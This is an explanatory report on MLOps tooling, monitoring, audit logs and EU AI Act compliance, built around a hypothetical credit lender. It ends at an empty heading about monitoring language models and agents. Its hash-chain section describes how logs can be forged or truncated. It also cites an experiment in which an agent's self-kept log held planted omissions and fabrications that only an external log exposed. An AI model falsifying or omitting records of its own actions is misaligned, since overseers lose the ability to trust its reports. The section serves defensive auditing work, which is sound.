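# Whether MLOps tooling improves visibility into AI systems and lowers the cost of compliance

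## What the tools do, what the law requires and what would count as evidence

MLOps (machine learning operations) tooling is software for building, deploying, recording and monitoring machine-learning systems, including language models and agents (programs in which a model plans and carries out a task in several steps). *AI Application Operations* (Jönsson, Tiger and colleagues, 2026), a framework that grew out of work with companies, Swedish public agencies and research institutes, lists the usual parts as experiment tracking, model training, deployment and monitoring. Organisations differ a good deal in how much of this they have. On a Microsoft scale used in the paper, level 0 means scripts run by hand with no tracking of model performance, and level 4 means a fully automated system that continually retrains its models.

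Companies that sell MLOps tools say the tools show an organisation what its AI systems are doing and reduce the work of complying with rules such as the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. To test either claim, we need to know what the tools record, what the Act requires, and which kinds of study could show whether the claim is true.

### A credit-scoring system from training to daily use

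A hypothetical lender wants a model to estimate, from an application form and a credit history, how likely an applicant is to default. Its data scientists train forty candidate models. An experiment tracker stores the versions of the training data and code, the settings and the test results for each one, so that six months later someone can still find out why they chose candidate 31. The chosen model goes into a model registry, a catalogue that records each model's version number, the training run that produced it, who approved it and whether it is in use.

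Once the model is live, the system automatically writes logs, which are time-stamped records of events. Here, each log covers one scored application and holds the inputs, the score, the model version and the decision. Scoring takes several steps (fetch the credit file, compute the inputs, run the model, apply the cut-off), and a trace links the records of all the steps for one request. The aai-institute's *Record Keeping*, a guide that matches engineering practices to the Act, also recommends storing users' changes, which at the lender would mean the cases where a loan officer overrode the score.

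A monitor is a program that computes a measure from live data and raises an alert when the measure crosses a threshold. The lender might measure the share of applications with no stated income and set the alert at 5 per cent. Other monitors look for drift, a change over time in the data a model receives, in its outputs, or in the relation between inputs and correct answers. The lender most wants to know whether the scores are right, but this is the hardest thing to monitor because it requires ground truth, the real outcome against which to judge a score. The lender gets that only when a borrower repays or defaults, perhaps two years later, and never gets it for applicants it turned away.

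Dashboards show staff the monitors' readings. Reports gather the records for managers, auditors, regulators and others who were not watching the dashboards. While the Act was still a draft, *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (Brajovic, Wagner and colleagues, 2023) proposed four standard documents for this purpose, covering the use case, the data, the model and its operation.

The logs and monitors used for ordinary software miss many problems in machine-learning systems. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 academic and industry sources, points out that such a system can stay online and return valid responses while its accuracy or fairness deteriorates, without producing a software error. The review divides a machine-learning system into five layers: the preparation of the input data, the model's path from input to output,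 the steps an agent takes if the system has one, the servers, and the business application on top. A fault can start in one layer and surface in another, but none of the 94 sources covers monitoring across the whole system.

### The Act's duties and when they apply

The Act places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, for which it requires logging, documentation, risk management and human oversight. Credit scoring is listed as a high-risk use in Annex III. Most of the duties fall on the provider, which develops a system (or has it developed) and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. Some fall on the deployer, which uses the system in its work. Our lender is both provider and deployer because it built the model it uses.

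Seven articles of the EU AI Act describe work that MLOps tooling might ease, including *Article 9*, *Article 12* and *Article 72*. The European Commission publishes the current wording of each article on a separate page. That wording includes the amendments made by the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law of July 2026.

- Article 9 obliges the provider to run a risk management process for as long as the system exists, and to test the system against metrics and thresholds set beforehand.
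- Article 11 obliges the provider to draw up technical documentation, the file, specified in Annex IV, that shows how the system meets the requirements.
- Article 12 demands that the system be able to record events automatically over its whole lifetime.
- Article 14, as given on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* page, demands a design that lets people oversee the system effectively while it is in use.
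- Article 15 demands accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, in the summary by Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*.
- Article 17 obliges the provider to keep a quality management system, in proportion to the size of its organisation.
- Article 72 obliges the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, and to check with them that the system still complies.

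The monitoring plan under Article 72 belongs in the technical documentation under Article 11, and the monitoring data must be used in the risk assessment under Article 9. The suppliers' best argument is therefore that one well-kept set of records could serve several duties.

Six of the seven duties do not apply yet. Articles 9, 11, 12, 14, 15 and 17 are in Sections 2 and 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which the European Parliament and Council have postponed. These sections will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, including the lender's, and from 2 August 2028 to systems covered by the product-safety laws in Annex I, such as those for medical devices. The legislators said they postponed the dates because neither the technical standards nor the national authorities were ready.

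Article 72 is an exception because it is in Chapter IX, which the postponement does not cover. It therefore formally applies from 2 August 2026, the Act's general application date. It will have little practical effect before December 2027, however, because the postponed part contains both the rules that classify a system as high-risk and the requirements against which a provider must monitor. The Commission's guidance on the monitoring plan, with a template, is due by 2 September 2027, according to the official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database.

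There is also an exemption for older systems. If the lender puts its scoring system into service before 2 December 2027, the high-risk duties reach it only once the lender changes the design significantly. (Providers and deployers of systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.)

As of December 2026, no lender has had to produce technical documentation for a high-risk system under the Act, so any figure for the hours a tool saves on that task is either a forecast or a measurement of preparatory work.

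### Two claims and what each depends on

One claim is that the tools improve visibility, meaning how well people can find out what a deployed system did, whether it was faulty, and why. Suppose a partner website changes its form, and monthly income starts arriving in the field for yearly income. Applicants now look twelve times poorer, so the model turns many of them down, but no program crashes. The tools help only if they record the incoming values and people notice the change, trace it to the form, and correct the field or halt the scoring.

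Oversight is the ability of people to notice a problem in a system and to correct or stop it in time, so it requires action as well as visibility. The EU AI Act calls for both visibility and oversight. The European Commission's *Recital 155* page, which gives the purpose of post-market monitoring, refers to taking corrective action "in a timely manner".

A break at any link loses the case, so the probabilities multiply:

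P(action) = P(record) × P(notice, given a record) × P(understand, given notice) × P(act, given understanding)

If each of the four links works 90 per cent of the time, the lender deals with 66 per cent of its faults. If staff can instead explain only 30 per cent of the faults they notice, the figure falls to 22 per cent, and perfect recording would then raise it to only 24 per cent. These numbers are made up, but they show why a tool's effect on visibility depends so much on which link it strengthens.

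The approaches that Naveed and colleagues review largely automate observing the system, detecting problems and reporting the findings, while people still do much of the work of setting up monitors, investigating alerts and responding to them. The tools are therefore strongest at recording and detecting problems. The aai-institute's *Human Oversight* is consistent with this. It identifies three types of obligation in Article 14 and ties almost all of its engineering practices to one of them, that the person in charge can observe the system. A dashboard warning helps only a little with a different obligation, that this person understands the outputs and does not rely on them too heavily.

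The other claim is that the tools reduce compliance labour, the hours people spend interpreting rules, gathering evidence, writing documents, reviewing findings and answering auditors. This also depends on four conditions. The law must require the task, or there is no compliance labour to save. A program must be able to do the task, and the lender must use one to do it. Finally, the people who used to do the task must stop, though a careful compliance officer may well keep checking every automated report line by line.

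Article 9 requires testing a model against thresholds fixed in advance, which a program can do overnight, but it also requires somebody to judge the remaining risk acceptable, which no monitoring tool can do. Interpreting the law is slow too. According to the literature that Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues survey in *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (2026), turning a regulation into software requirements remains largely manual and error-prone in practice. Punzi and colleagues, several of whom work at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, call compliance with the technical requirements only "a first level of conformity". The rest depends on organisational procedures and on who in the firm is responsible for what.

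In a hypothetical example, the lender spends 100 hours a year on test reports. A program could do 60 hours of that work, and the lender automates 40. Staff still spend 20 hours rechecking half of the automated work, and another 8 adjusting thresholds and keeping the tool running. The lender saves only 12 hours a year, even though a vendor could accurately advertise the task as 60 per cent automatable.

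Tools can improve visibility without lowering the cost of compliance, or the reverse, and sometimes improving one makes the other worse. A lender that installs twenty new monitors will probably learn more about its system, but will certainly have more alerts to investigate. Software that fills in a compliance form from a template may save days of writing without adding to anyone's knowledge of the system.

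### Five grades of evidence

The evidence on these claims ranges from advertising to experiment, and it helps to grade it by how it came about.

A supplier's statement ranks lowest as evidence. Openlayer, which sells a platform for evaluating and observing AI systems, writes in *EU AI Act risk management system requirements* (2026) that most compliance programmes fall apart because "there's no infrastructure connecting policy to proof". That may be true, but Openlayer sells a product meant to solve this problem. A supplier's statement is good evidence of what a product is meant to do, and a buyer can usually check whether a feature exists. It proves very little about the size of a benefit, because the supplier decides which results to publish.

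In a commissioned study, a company pays for research into the benefits of a product it sells. If the study explains its method, it is worth more than a bare claim, because readers can see how the total was calculated and dispute parts of it. It can establish that certain customers report certain savings, but not what an ordinary buyer would save, especially if the seller helped pick the customers or the hours are the customers' own guesses.

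Surveys reach many more organisations than case studies do, so they can reveal patterns that no single case would show. A survey association is a finding that firms which use a tool also report, for example, fewer incidents or shorter audits. It does not show that the tool caused the difference. A bank with a large compliance department is more likely to buy monitoring software and more likely to pass its audits smoothly, and it might have passed them just as smoothly without the software.

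Researchers can test a tool on stored data, ideally data for which they already know the right answer. The lender could copy last year's applications, corrupt the income field in the copy, and measure how often and how quickly its monitor raises an alert. Anyone can repeat such a test, and it isolates what the software can do. It doesn't show whether the tool would catch faults that nobody thought to plant, or whether an analyst would open the alert.

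Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues ran a similar test on a compliance tool, TERE4AI, which reads a system's documentation and writes out what the Act requires of that system. It generated 250 requirements for two open-source systems, one that ranks job applicants and one that analyses medical scans. Five experts in AI ethics rated a sample of 37, and the majority found nearly all of them correct, complete, clear and specific to the system. This is decent evidence that a program can draft such requirements, so it supports the "a program can do it" condition of the labour claim. The other conditions remain open because the study's research questions cover the quality of the output, not the hours a developer saves.

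The top grade covers two study designs. A live-production evaluation tests a tool on a system in real use, under normal working conditions. A controlled comparison measures people or teams who have the tool against similar ones who do not, preferably assigned at random. A live evaluation can trace a fault from the record to the repair, but if it has no comparison group, it may not show what the staff would have caught without the tool. A controlled comparison does show this, but usually for only one firm and one period, and a rare failure may not occur during the study.

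Comparing the same firm before and after it buys a tool is a weaker substitute, and the Omnibus has made it weaker still for the next few years. It allows small and medium-sized companies, and somewhat larger firms, to submit their technical documentation on a simplified form. If one of these firms buys a documentation tool in 2027 and spends less time on paperwork than it had planned, it could easily credit the software with hours saved by the simplified form.

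Evidence of the top grade is scarce. Of the 94 sources that Naveed and colleagues reviewed, 78 present a monitoring approach or tool. Forty-five of those, more than half, offer no formal evaluation, 24 report offline or controlled tests, and nine evaluate monitoring in live production. The middle group mixes tests on stored data with controlled experiments, so it covers two of the grades used here. The approaches without a formal evaluation may still work, but a buyer has to take that on trust. For generative AI, the newest part of the market, material from outside academic publishing and vendors' claims dominate.

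## Logging and reconstructing what a system did

MLOps tools are good at recording what a system did, which is the first step toward repairing a fault. Choosing what to record is harder, because details that nobody stored at the time are usually unavailable later.

Suppose the lender adds an assistant, a language model that answers loan officers' questions by searching the lending manual and reading the passages it finds. An officer reviewing a ski instructor's application asks how to count seasonal income. The manual's rule is to count half of it, but the assistant tells the officer to count all of it. The officer enters €30,000 instead of €15,000, and the lender approves the loan. A year later the borrower stops paying, and someone has to find out what went wrong.

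### From one request to one trace

Instrumentation is code that developers add to a program to record what it does. When the officer's question arrives, the first component gives it a random identifier, which accompanies every later call. Each step then records the identifier, the time, the step that called it, and details of its own work. For a scoring model, these details are the model version, the input values (features) and the score. For a language model, they are the version, the full prompt, the retrieved documents, the settings and the output. If a person acts on the result, the program records that too. A collector then gathers the records with the same identifier and orders them into the trace.

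| Time | Step | Contents of the record |
|---|---|---|
| 10:02:11 | Question arrives | Officer 114, application 20933, text of the question |
| 10:02:12 | Program searches the manual | Manual version 8, search terms, text of passages 4.2 and 4.7 |
| 10:02:14 | Language model answers | Model version, full prompt, temperature 1.0, answer "count in full" |
| 10:03:40 | Officer acts | Income field changed from €15,000 to €30,000 |
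| 10:03:41 | Scoring model runs | Candidate 31, all inputs, default risk 6 per cent |
| 10:03:41 | Program applies the cut-off | Limit 8 per cent, loan approved |

An investigator can find the error quickly from this trace. The language model received the correct rule in passage 4.2 but still answered wrongly, and the officer changed the income 86 seconds later. The scoring model then worked correctly, but on the wrong income.

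The trace is most likely to break between the third and fourth rows, because the officer reads the answer in one program and types the income into another. Unless the developers add the identifier to the loan form too, the lender will have records of the wrong answer and the changed income but no way to connect them.

Two other details in the table are easy to leave out. One is the temperature. A language model gives every possible next word a score and then draws a word at random, with better-scoring words more likely to come up. The temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the top scores. If the answer turns on a choice between two words, and the right word leads by *d* points, the chance of the wrong one at temperature *T* is

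P(wrong) = 1 / (1 + e^(d/T))

When the right word leads by one point, the assistant answers wrongly 27 per cent of the time at temperature 1 and 0.7 per cent of the time at temperature 0.2. A lender whose log records the answer but not the temperature can't tell whether to expect the same mistake in about one in four similar cases or one in 150. An engineer who repeats the question at temperature 0, where the model always picks the top word, will get the right answer every time and may well close the case.

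The other detail is the version of the corpus, the collection of documents that the assistant searches (here, the manual). If the record holds only passage numbers and a colleague has rewritten passage 4.2 since March, the investigator will see only the new text. It says that seasonal income counts by half, so the investigator may blame the model when the old passage said "in full" and the model applied it correctly. In that case the fault was in the manual, and other officers probably made the same mistake. Storing the text of the retrieved passages settles this question. To find out which better passages the search missed, the lender would need the whole manual as it stood that day.

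A lender doesn't control everything a replay requires. Punzi and colleagues point out that an outside supplier's model updates can make an applicant's scores inconsistent. A lender that rents a closed model can log the prompt, the answer and the version name, but it can't run that version again after the supplier retires it.

Engineers can use the experiment tracker to trace the lender's own scoring model back to its training data. The aai-institute also recommends giving each run a unique identifier so that engineers can reconstruct how the model was developed.

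### What Articles 12, 19 and 26 require

In the European Commission's text, the first of Article 12's three paragraphs sets out the general duty to make automatic recording possible. This is a design requirement, so the provider has to build in the logging before anyone uses the system.

Under paragraph 2, the records must cover events relevant to identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, to the provider's post-market monitoring, and to the deployer's monitoring of the system in use. The paragraph doesn't mention prompts, temperatures or manual versions. The aai-institute notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record, so the lender has to decide what to log based on these purposes. A wrong income that led to an approval is plainly relevant to risk. The temperature is too, if the argument above is right, but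 a competent engineer or an auditor could disagree.

Only paragraph 3 lists specific items to log: the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. This list applies only to remote biometric identification, such as a system that compares faces in a crowd with a police database, so a credit-scoring system does not have to meet it.

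*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025), a catalogue of technical checks, divides record-keeping for ordinary systems into operational logs, version control, the lineage of models and datasets, and rules for retention and deletion. MLOps tools already provide most of the first three.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, goes further and argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls, versions and errors fall short of Article 12 where people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody exercised. This is sound engineering advice but a less certain reading of the law. The ski instructor's loan went wrong partly because an officer trusted an answer, and a log without the fourth row would not show that. However, paragraph 3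 of the article, which covers biometric systems, mentions the people involved and paragraph 2 does not, so a provider could reasonably infer that the legislators left them out deliberately.

Article 19, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the provider to keep the logs under its control, and the European Commission's *Article 26* requires the same of the deployer. Each must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Six months would be too short for the lender, because it would have deleted the inputs behind its scores by the time borrowers defaulted and it knew which scores were wrong.

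Financial institutions whose internal governance is already regulated by EU financial services law keep the logs as part of the documentation they maintain under that law. Complying with those governance rules also counts as fulfilling the deployer's general duty to monitor the system. Part of this work is therefore not new for a bank, and a supplier overstates the saving if it counts all of it as an extra burden that its tool removes.

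Companies that buy a system depend on its provider to explain how to collect the logs, and datenschutz notizen's *AI logging under the EU AI Act* points out that the provider must supply this explanation. Even if a tool keeps complete logs, the company may not be able to use them. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, describes mid-sized firms that have a retention policy but often have no proof that it covers the AI system or that someone knows how to retrieve the records.

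### How a hash chain exposes changes to a log

An auditor will care about tampering even though Article 12 does not mention it, because a log that the lender can edit without detection is weak evidence of what the lender did.

The usual protection is a hash chain. A hash function turns any text into a short string of fixed length, and changing a single character of the text gives a completely different string. In a hash chain, the hash of each record covers both that record and the hash before it. For the fifth record in the trace:

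h₅ = H(record 5 + h₄)

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a small working audit trail. Each entry holds an identifier, a time, the model, dataset and deployment concerned, free-form details, the previous entry's hash and its own hash. A verification program recalculates the hashes from the first entry onward and reports where they first fail to match. An auditor can then filter the entries, for instance to list every approval that put a model into production.

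Suppose an employee tries to hide the officer's correction by changing €30,000 back to €15,000 in the fourth record. The program reports that the record no longer matches its hash. A more careful forger would also recalculate the fourth hash and every hash after it. *BioFirewall* (2026), which presents a biosecurity screening layer for AI agents, states that its own chain cannot expose such a forger if the same administrator controls both the log and the verifier. The remedy is to regularly deposit the latest hash with a second party, whose copy the forger can't change. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) anchors its records on a blockchain.

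Deleting the end of the log is even easier, because the remaining records still form a valid chain. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) warns that a log missing its newest entries therefore still passes verification. A copy of the latest hash and the number of entries, kept outside the log, would reveal the loss.

But an outside copy of the log doesn't help if an event was never logged. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment with 28 omissions and fabrications planted in the log that an agent's software keeps about itself. A hash chain over that log detected none of them, while a log kept outside the software detected all 28. With so few cases, the outside log's perfect score may not hold up in real use. The hash chain's result is more reliable because it follows from the design. A chain protects whatever entries it receives, so it can't detect an event that was never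 logged or an entry that was false when it was logged.

It follows, according to the same paper, that one authenticated record of a forbidden action is enough to refute a claim that the agent always obeyed its rules, but confirming the claim requires independent records that would have shown any violation.

Logs can miss events even when nobody intends it. According to *No Decision Without a Record*, several published designs write audit records in the background or let an action go ahead when logging fails. Under heavy load, such a system could approve loans without recording them. Blocking any action that the system cannot record makes the log more complete, but it also means that a full disk can stop the lending. A program may also record an approval that it then fails to deliver.

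The lender can easily check the log for gaps by comparing it with its payment system's separate ledger of loans paid out. If the ledger shows 1,204 loans for March and the log holds traces for only 1,198, six traces are missing, even if the chain verifies.

*Auditable Agents* (2026) grades agent systems' logs on a scale from unverified, through append-only and hash-chained, to signed and verifiable by a third party. Only two of the approaches it surveyed had any tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records.

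### Detailed logs and data protection

The trace is useful because it holds so much about the ski instructor and officer 114. But the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits personal data to what the purpose requires, and limits how long anyone may keep them in a form that identifies people.

The AI Act does not override these limits. The Omnibus did not change the wording of Articles 12, 19 and 26, but the text from the Council of the EU (2026) restates that EU data protection law applies to personal data processed in connection with the Act's duties. The lender cannot use Article 12 to justify keeping applicants' income data indefinitely.

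The lender can resolve part of the conflict by separating the fields. The temperature, the model version and the text of the manual contain no personal data, so it can keep them for years. It needs the features, which are personal, for about two years to compare scores with repayments, and it should be able to justify that. It will find it much harder to justify keeping the full text of the prompt, which may include what an officer typed about an applicant's divorce.

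Deleting an old record also breaks every link after it in the hash chain. A common solution is to encrypt the personal details separately and chain only the encrypted version, so the lender can later destroy the key without breaking the chain. This takes extra engineering, and the working version in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* leaves confidentiality out of scope.

### A startup installs a tracing tool

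There is little evidence on what any of this costs a real team. *Engaged AI Governance* (Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos, 2026) studies a startup that makes software for training and supporting industrial workers, with about ten people in development and related roles. None of its products counted as high-risk, but its leaders wanted to prepare for the Act anyway. Jarvers did the research while serving as the firm's AI governance officer, an arrangement known as insider action research. Papakyriakopoulos had no connection with the firm.

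The researchers condensed the relevant articles into 14 requirements and brought them to a 90-minute workshop in November 2025. Three AI engineers, four full-stack developers and a product owner described what they already did about each requirement and proposed next steps. The researchers then tracked three of the resulting actions over eight weeks.

The largest was installing Langfuse, an open-source tool that records traces of language-model applications. Two developers needed about 32 person-hours over two working days. They ran into trouble on the first day because the firm wanted to host the tool itself. The chief technology officer allowed only one more day because a customer deadline was close.

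Langfuse was running in production within the eight weeks, and the team liked it. One AI engineer explained that customers' descriptions of errors had often been incomplete, but "now we can trace exactly what happened". This is evidence that Langfuse improved visibility and did more than record events, because the traces helped staff understand faults that customers had already noticed. However, it is only one engineer's impression, and the study did not measure how long a diagnosis took before or after Langfuse was introduced.

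Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos judged that the installation only partly met Article 12. The tool could record events relevant to risk and post-market monitoring, but it logged use by customer organisation, not by individual person. They compared this with the duty in paragraph 3 to identify the people who verify results, which would bind a biometric identification system but not most other high-risk products. The missing names would still matter to an investigator, because the lender's trace would show "the lender" instead of "officer 114", and nobody could ask the officer why the answer had seemed right. Logging by person would have meant changing the firm's authentication and logging architecture, and might have raised privacy problems.

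The other two actions were smaller. An audit of whether users could tell they were dealing with AI took about two hours. The firm's chatbot already had a telling name, a familiar AI icon and an introductory message, so the only work was to check these and record the result. Architecture diagrams for the technical documentation took about eight hours, including interviews with three developers. The diagrams covered only part of what Annex IV requires. The developers rated the diagrams' value beyond compliance as "negligible" and worried about keeping them up to date.

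This contrast also appeared in the workshop. The participants placed all 14 strategies on a map of impact against effort, arguing until they agreed. They put disclosure and human oversight in or near the corner for quick wins. They classed logging and the other performance requirements as big projects, valuable but laborious. They put technical documentation, data governance and formal risk management in the quadrant for high effort and low impact, labelled "Money Pit".

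The map records the beliefs of eight developers, who are not the intended readers of an auditor's file. Even so, it suggests which tools a team will keep using after the first month. Engineers wanted traces for debugging before anyone mentioned Article 12, but nobody on the team had wanted a risk register. Even after a workshop meant to show them where compliance and quality overlap, seven of the eight agreed that governance requirements compete with product improvements for time.

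The study has considerable limits. It covers one small firm, which already held two relevant ISO certificates and had chosen to prepare early. Jarvers had a professional stake in the work going well, and colleagues may have answered more kindly than strangers would, although an outside co-facilitator took independent notes. Eight weeks is also too short to show whether anyone maintains the tool.

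The study reports hours spent on compliance but doesn't show that the tool saved any. The three actions took about 42 hours, and the workshop took another 12 hours of the participants' time. There was no comparable team without Langfuse, and the firm had no high-risk system whose paperwork the tool could have shortened. The team planned to reuse its traces for performance metrics and post-market monitoring, in line with the suppliers' argument that one set of records can serve several duties. At the end of the eight weeks, this was still on a 12-month roadmap.

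## Detecting changes in data and output quality

Traces reveal a fault only if somebody reads them, and at the lender, the assistant's wrong answer about seasonal income sat in the records for a year because nothing drew attention to it. Monitors can flag a fault much sooner, and they detect changes in data well. But these changes are often harmless, and a serious fault can occur while the data looks normal. To distinguish harmless changes from serious faults, the lender needs to know whether its scores were right, which it usually learns late or never.

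### From reference data to an alert

To build a drift monitor, the lender chooses reference data that represent normal conditions, such as the applications it used to train the scoring model, and a live window, such as the past week's applications. The monitor calculates a single number for the difference between the two and compares it with a threshold.

A common measure in credit scoring is the population stability index (PSI), which compares how applicants spread across bands. Suppose the lender sorts them into incomes below €30,000, from €30,000 to €60,000, and above €60,000. If *p* is a band's share of the reference data and *q* is its share of the live window, then

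PSI = Σ (p − q) ln(p/q)

| Income band | Reference share *p* | Live share *q* | (p − q) ln(p/q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.022 |
| Middle | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| High | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.041 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 0.063 |

No term can be negative, because p − q and ln(p/q) always have the same sign, so a rise in one band can't cancel a fall in another. Both the high and low bands moved by ten points, but the high band contributes nearly twice as much because it is smaller, which makes the relative change larger. Analysts usually treat a PSI below 0.1 as stable and one above 0.25 as a large shift, so the lender's 0.063 raises no alert. These thresholds are rules of thumb and aren't based on when this credit model would start to fail.

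PSI also ignores the number of applications. For the shift in the table, it is 0.063 whether the live window contains 100 applications or 1,000, although chance alone would produce a shift that large about 3 per cent of the time with 100 and almost never with 1,000. A statistical test accounts for the number of applications, but given enough of them, it flags shifts too small to matter. Chance can also inflate PSI in small windows. If the lender used ten bands and only 100 applications, PSI would exceed 0.1 in roughly one window in three with no real change.

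The choice of reference data matters as much as the threshold. Suppose two per cent of applicants move from the low band to the high band every month. PSI never rises above 0.003 if the lender compares each month with the one before, but it reaches 0.35 within a year if the lender compares each month with the training data. However, a fixed reference will trigger an alert every December if people borrow differently before Christmas. In their 2026 review, Naveed and colleagues recommend using past data only to set provisional thresholds, then checking these on data from a later period and reviewing them when the model or its conditions change.

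### Why drift and accuracy come apart

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, an earlier review by Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025), distinguishes data drift, in which the inputs change, from concept drift, in which the relation between inputs and correct answers changes. According to the review, engineers use drift as a stand-in for accuracy when the correct answers are missing. Three changes at the lender show how misleading this can be.

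| Change | PSI for income | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| An advertising campaign attracts high earners | 0.55 | The model's accuracy rises from 89.8 to 91.6 per cent |
| A partner website sends monthly income as yearly income | 0.01 | One applicant in ten looks twelve times poorer |
| Interest rates rise | 0 | Borrowers with a predicted default risk of 6 per cent default 10 per cent of the time |

In the first row, the model is correct for 88 per cent of low earners, 90 per cent of middle earners and 94 per cent of high earners. The campaign reduces low earners' share of applicants from 0.5 to 0.2 and raises high earners' share from 0.2 to 0.5, while middle earners stay at 0.3. PSI rises far above the alert line, but nothing needs fixing because more of the applicants now belong to the group for which the model is most accurate.

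The partner website in the second row supplies a tenth of all applications. Its error pushes all of the partner's applicants into the low band, but across all applicants that band grows only from 50 to 55 per cent. PSI stays at a tenth of the alert line while the model wrongly rejects people every day. The lender would catch this by computing PSI separately for each website, because the partner's two upper bands would be empty. A simple rule would also work, such as an alert whenever a full-time employee's stated yearly income is below €8,000. *Data Validation for Machine Learning*, a 2019 Google paper by Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues, argues for this sort of care with inputs because data errors can cancel the benefits of a faster or more accurate algorithm. Naveed and colleagues' 2026 review nevertheless found that monitoring tools check subgroups much less often than they check thresholds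 or overall distributions.

The rise in interest rates is harder to detect. The same kinds of people apply with the same incomes and the model gives them the same scores, so monitors on the inputs and scores show zero drift. Only the repayments have changed. Of the 94 sources in the 2026 review, just two monitor concept drift. A lender that had only drift charts would know very little about its model's performance, which Article 72 requires it to monitor.

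### A hundred features, tested every day

Lenders rarely watch a single feature. Suppose ours tests 100 features a day at the 1 per cent level, so that each test has a 1 per cent chance of raising an alert when nothing has changed. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm on a given day is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

Staff therefore face a false alarm on about 63 per cent of days. Real features often move together, as income and the debt-to-income ratio do. When they do, false alarms come on fewer days, but several arrive at once.

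The lender could tighten each test to the 0.01 per cent level, which would cut false alarms to about 1 per cent of days but make the tests less sensitive to real faults. If a fault moved a feature's daily average by three times its usual day-to-day variation, the original tests would catch it on the first day 66 per cent of the time, and the stricter ones only 19 per cent of the time.

Waiting for a second failure is often better than making the test stricter. If the lender keeps the 1 per cent level but sends an alert only when the same feature fails on two consecutive days, false alarms also fall to about 1 per cent of days. This rule catches the same fault within two days 44 per cent of the time, against 34 per cent for the stricter test. However, it will miss any fault that lasts a single day, and a lender can wrongly reject many people in that time.

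*Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Grundy and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 91 practitioners in 11 countries, 70 per cent of whom had met problems in live systems. Respondents found it hard to set alert thresholds, and said that monitoring added to their workload and caused alert fatigue, the habit of ignoring alerts after too many false ones. Many still monitored by hand because automated tools were too complex or did not fit their needs. Respondents came mostly from social media and a paid survey panel, and over half had no more than three years' experience with machine learning, so the percentages may not hold for large banks. The difficulty with thresholds is better supported, since it also appears in 15 sources in the 2026 review.

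Better methods can reduce the share of false alarms. *Automatic and Precise Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) tested a data-checking method in a case study at a large technology company. On average, its precision (the share of alerts that are right) was 2.1 times that of an earlier method. The practical value of this improvement depends on the starting point. If one alert in ten was right before, about one in five is right afterwards, so most of the alerts engineers check are still false alarms.

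### When the right answer comes late or never

The lender would avoid most of these difficulties if it knew promptly which scores were wrong, but it has to wait about two years to find out. If it makes 1,200 loans a month and the default rate has risen from 6 to 10 per cent, it will have made 28,800 loans by the time the first month's loans are two years old. About 1,150 more of those loans will default than the model predicted.

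A proxy measure is something the lender can observe early that correlates with the outcome it cares about. Missed payments in the first three months are a good proxy for default, because borrowers who later default often struggle from the start. By tracking them, the lender would see the effect of higher interest rates within a few months. Loan officers' overrides and customers' complaints come even sooner, but they depend on people noticing a mistake.

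Proxies also need checking. When the two-year outcomes arrive, the lender can work out how many of the defaulters had missed an early payment, and how many borrowers who missed one went on to repay in full. In their 2026 review, Naveed and colleagues recommend doing this with a sample of cases that raised no alert as well as cases that did. Without the unflagged sample, the lender would never learn what its proxy misses. They also note that a retrained model or another intervention can change the relation between a proxy and the outcome it stands for, so one good check doesn't show that the proxy will stay reliable for years.

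Some methods estimate accuracy from predictions alone. If a model gives 100 borrowers a default risk of 6 per cent each, and its probabilities have been reliable, the lender should expect six defaults. The estimate adjusts well to a new mix of applicants, but after the rise in interest rates it would still be six when ten borrowers default.

*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* presents a more elaborate method called D3M, which uses disagreement between predictive models. Several models can agree on familiar cases but disagree on unfamiliar ones, where the training data do not settle the answer. Growing disagreement therefore suggests that the deployed model may get the new cases wrong, while a harmless shift should produce few alerts. The method performed well on standard benchmarks and on a large dataset from internal medicine, but these tests used stored data.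 Like PSI, it also cannot detect a change in outcomes if the patients or borrowers look exactly as before, because the models will still agree as much as they did.

Neither approach shows what would have happened to the people the lender turned away. To find out, the lender needs a holdout group, a small random sample of cases in which it does not act on the model's advice. Suppose the lender approves 100 randomly chosen applicants whom the model would have rejected, and 18 of them default. The true default rate among such applicants probably lies between 12 and 27 per cent. If the model had predicted 35 per cent, the lender would know that it was turning away too many people. The selection has to be random because loan officers would otherwise choose the applicants who looked safest.

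With a holdout group, the lender loses money on most of the 18 loans, the borrowers may end up worse off, and rules on responsible lending may forbid the experiment. The experiment also takes two years, so it reveals outcomes the lender would never have seen but does not make late ones arrive sooner. The drawbacks are far smaller for an online shop that lets through a random 1 per cent of the payments it suspects of fraud, because it learns within weeks which were fraudulent and loses only the value of the goods.

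### Monitors for language models and agents

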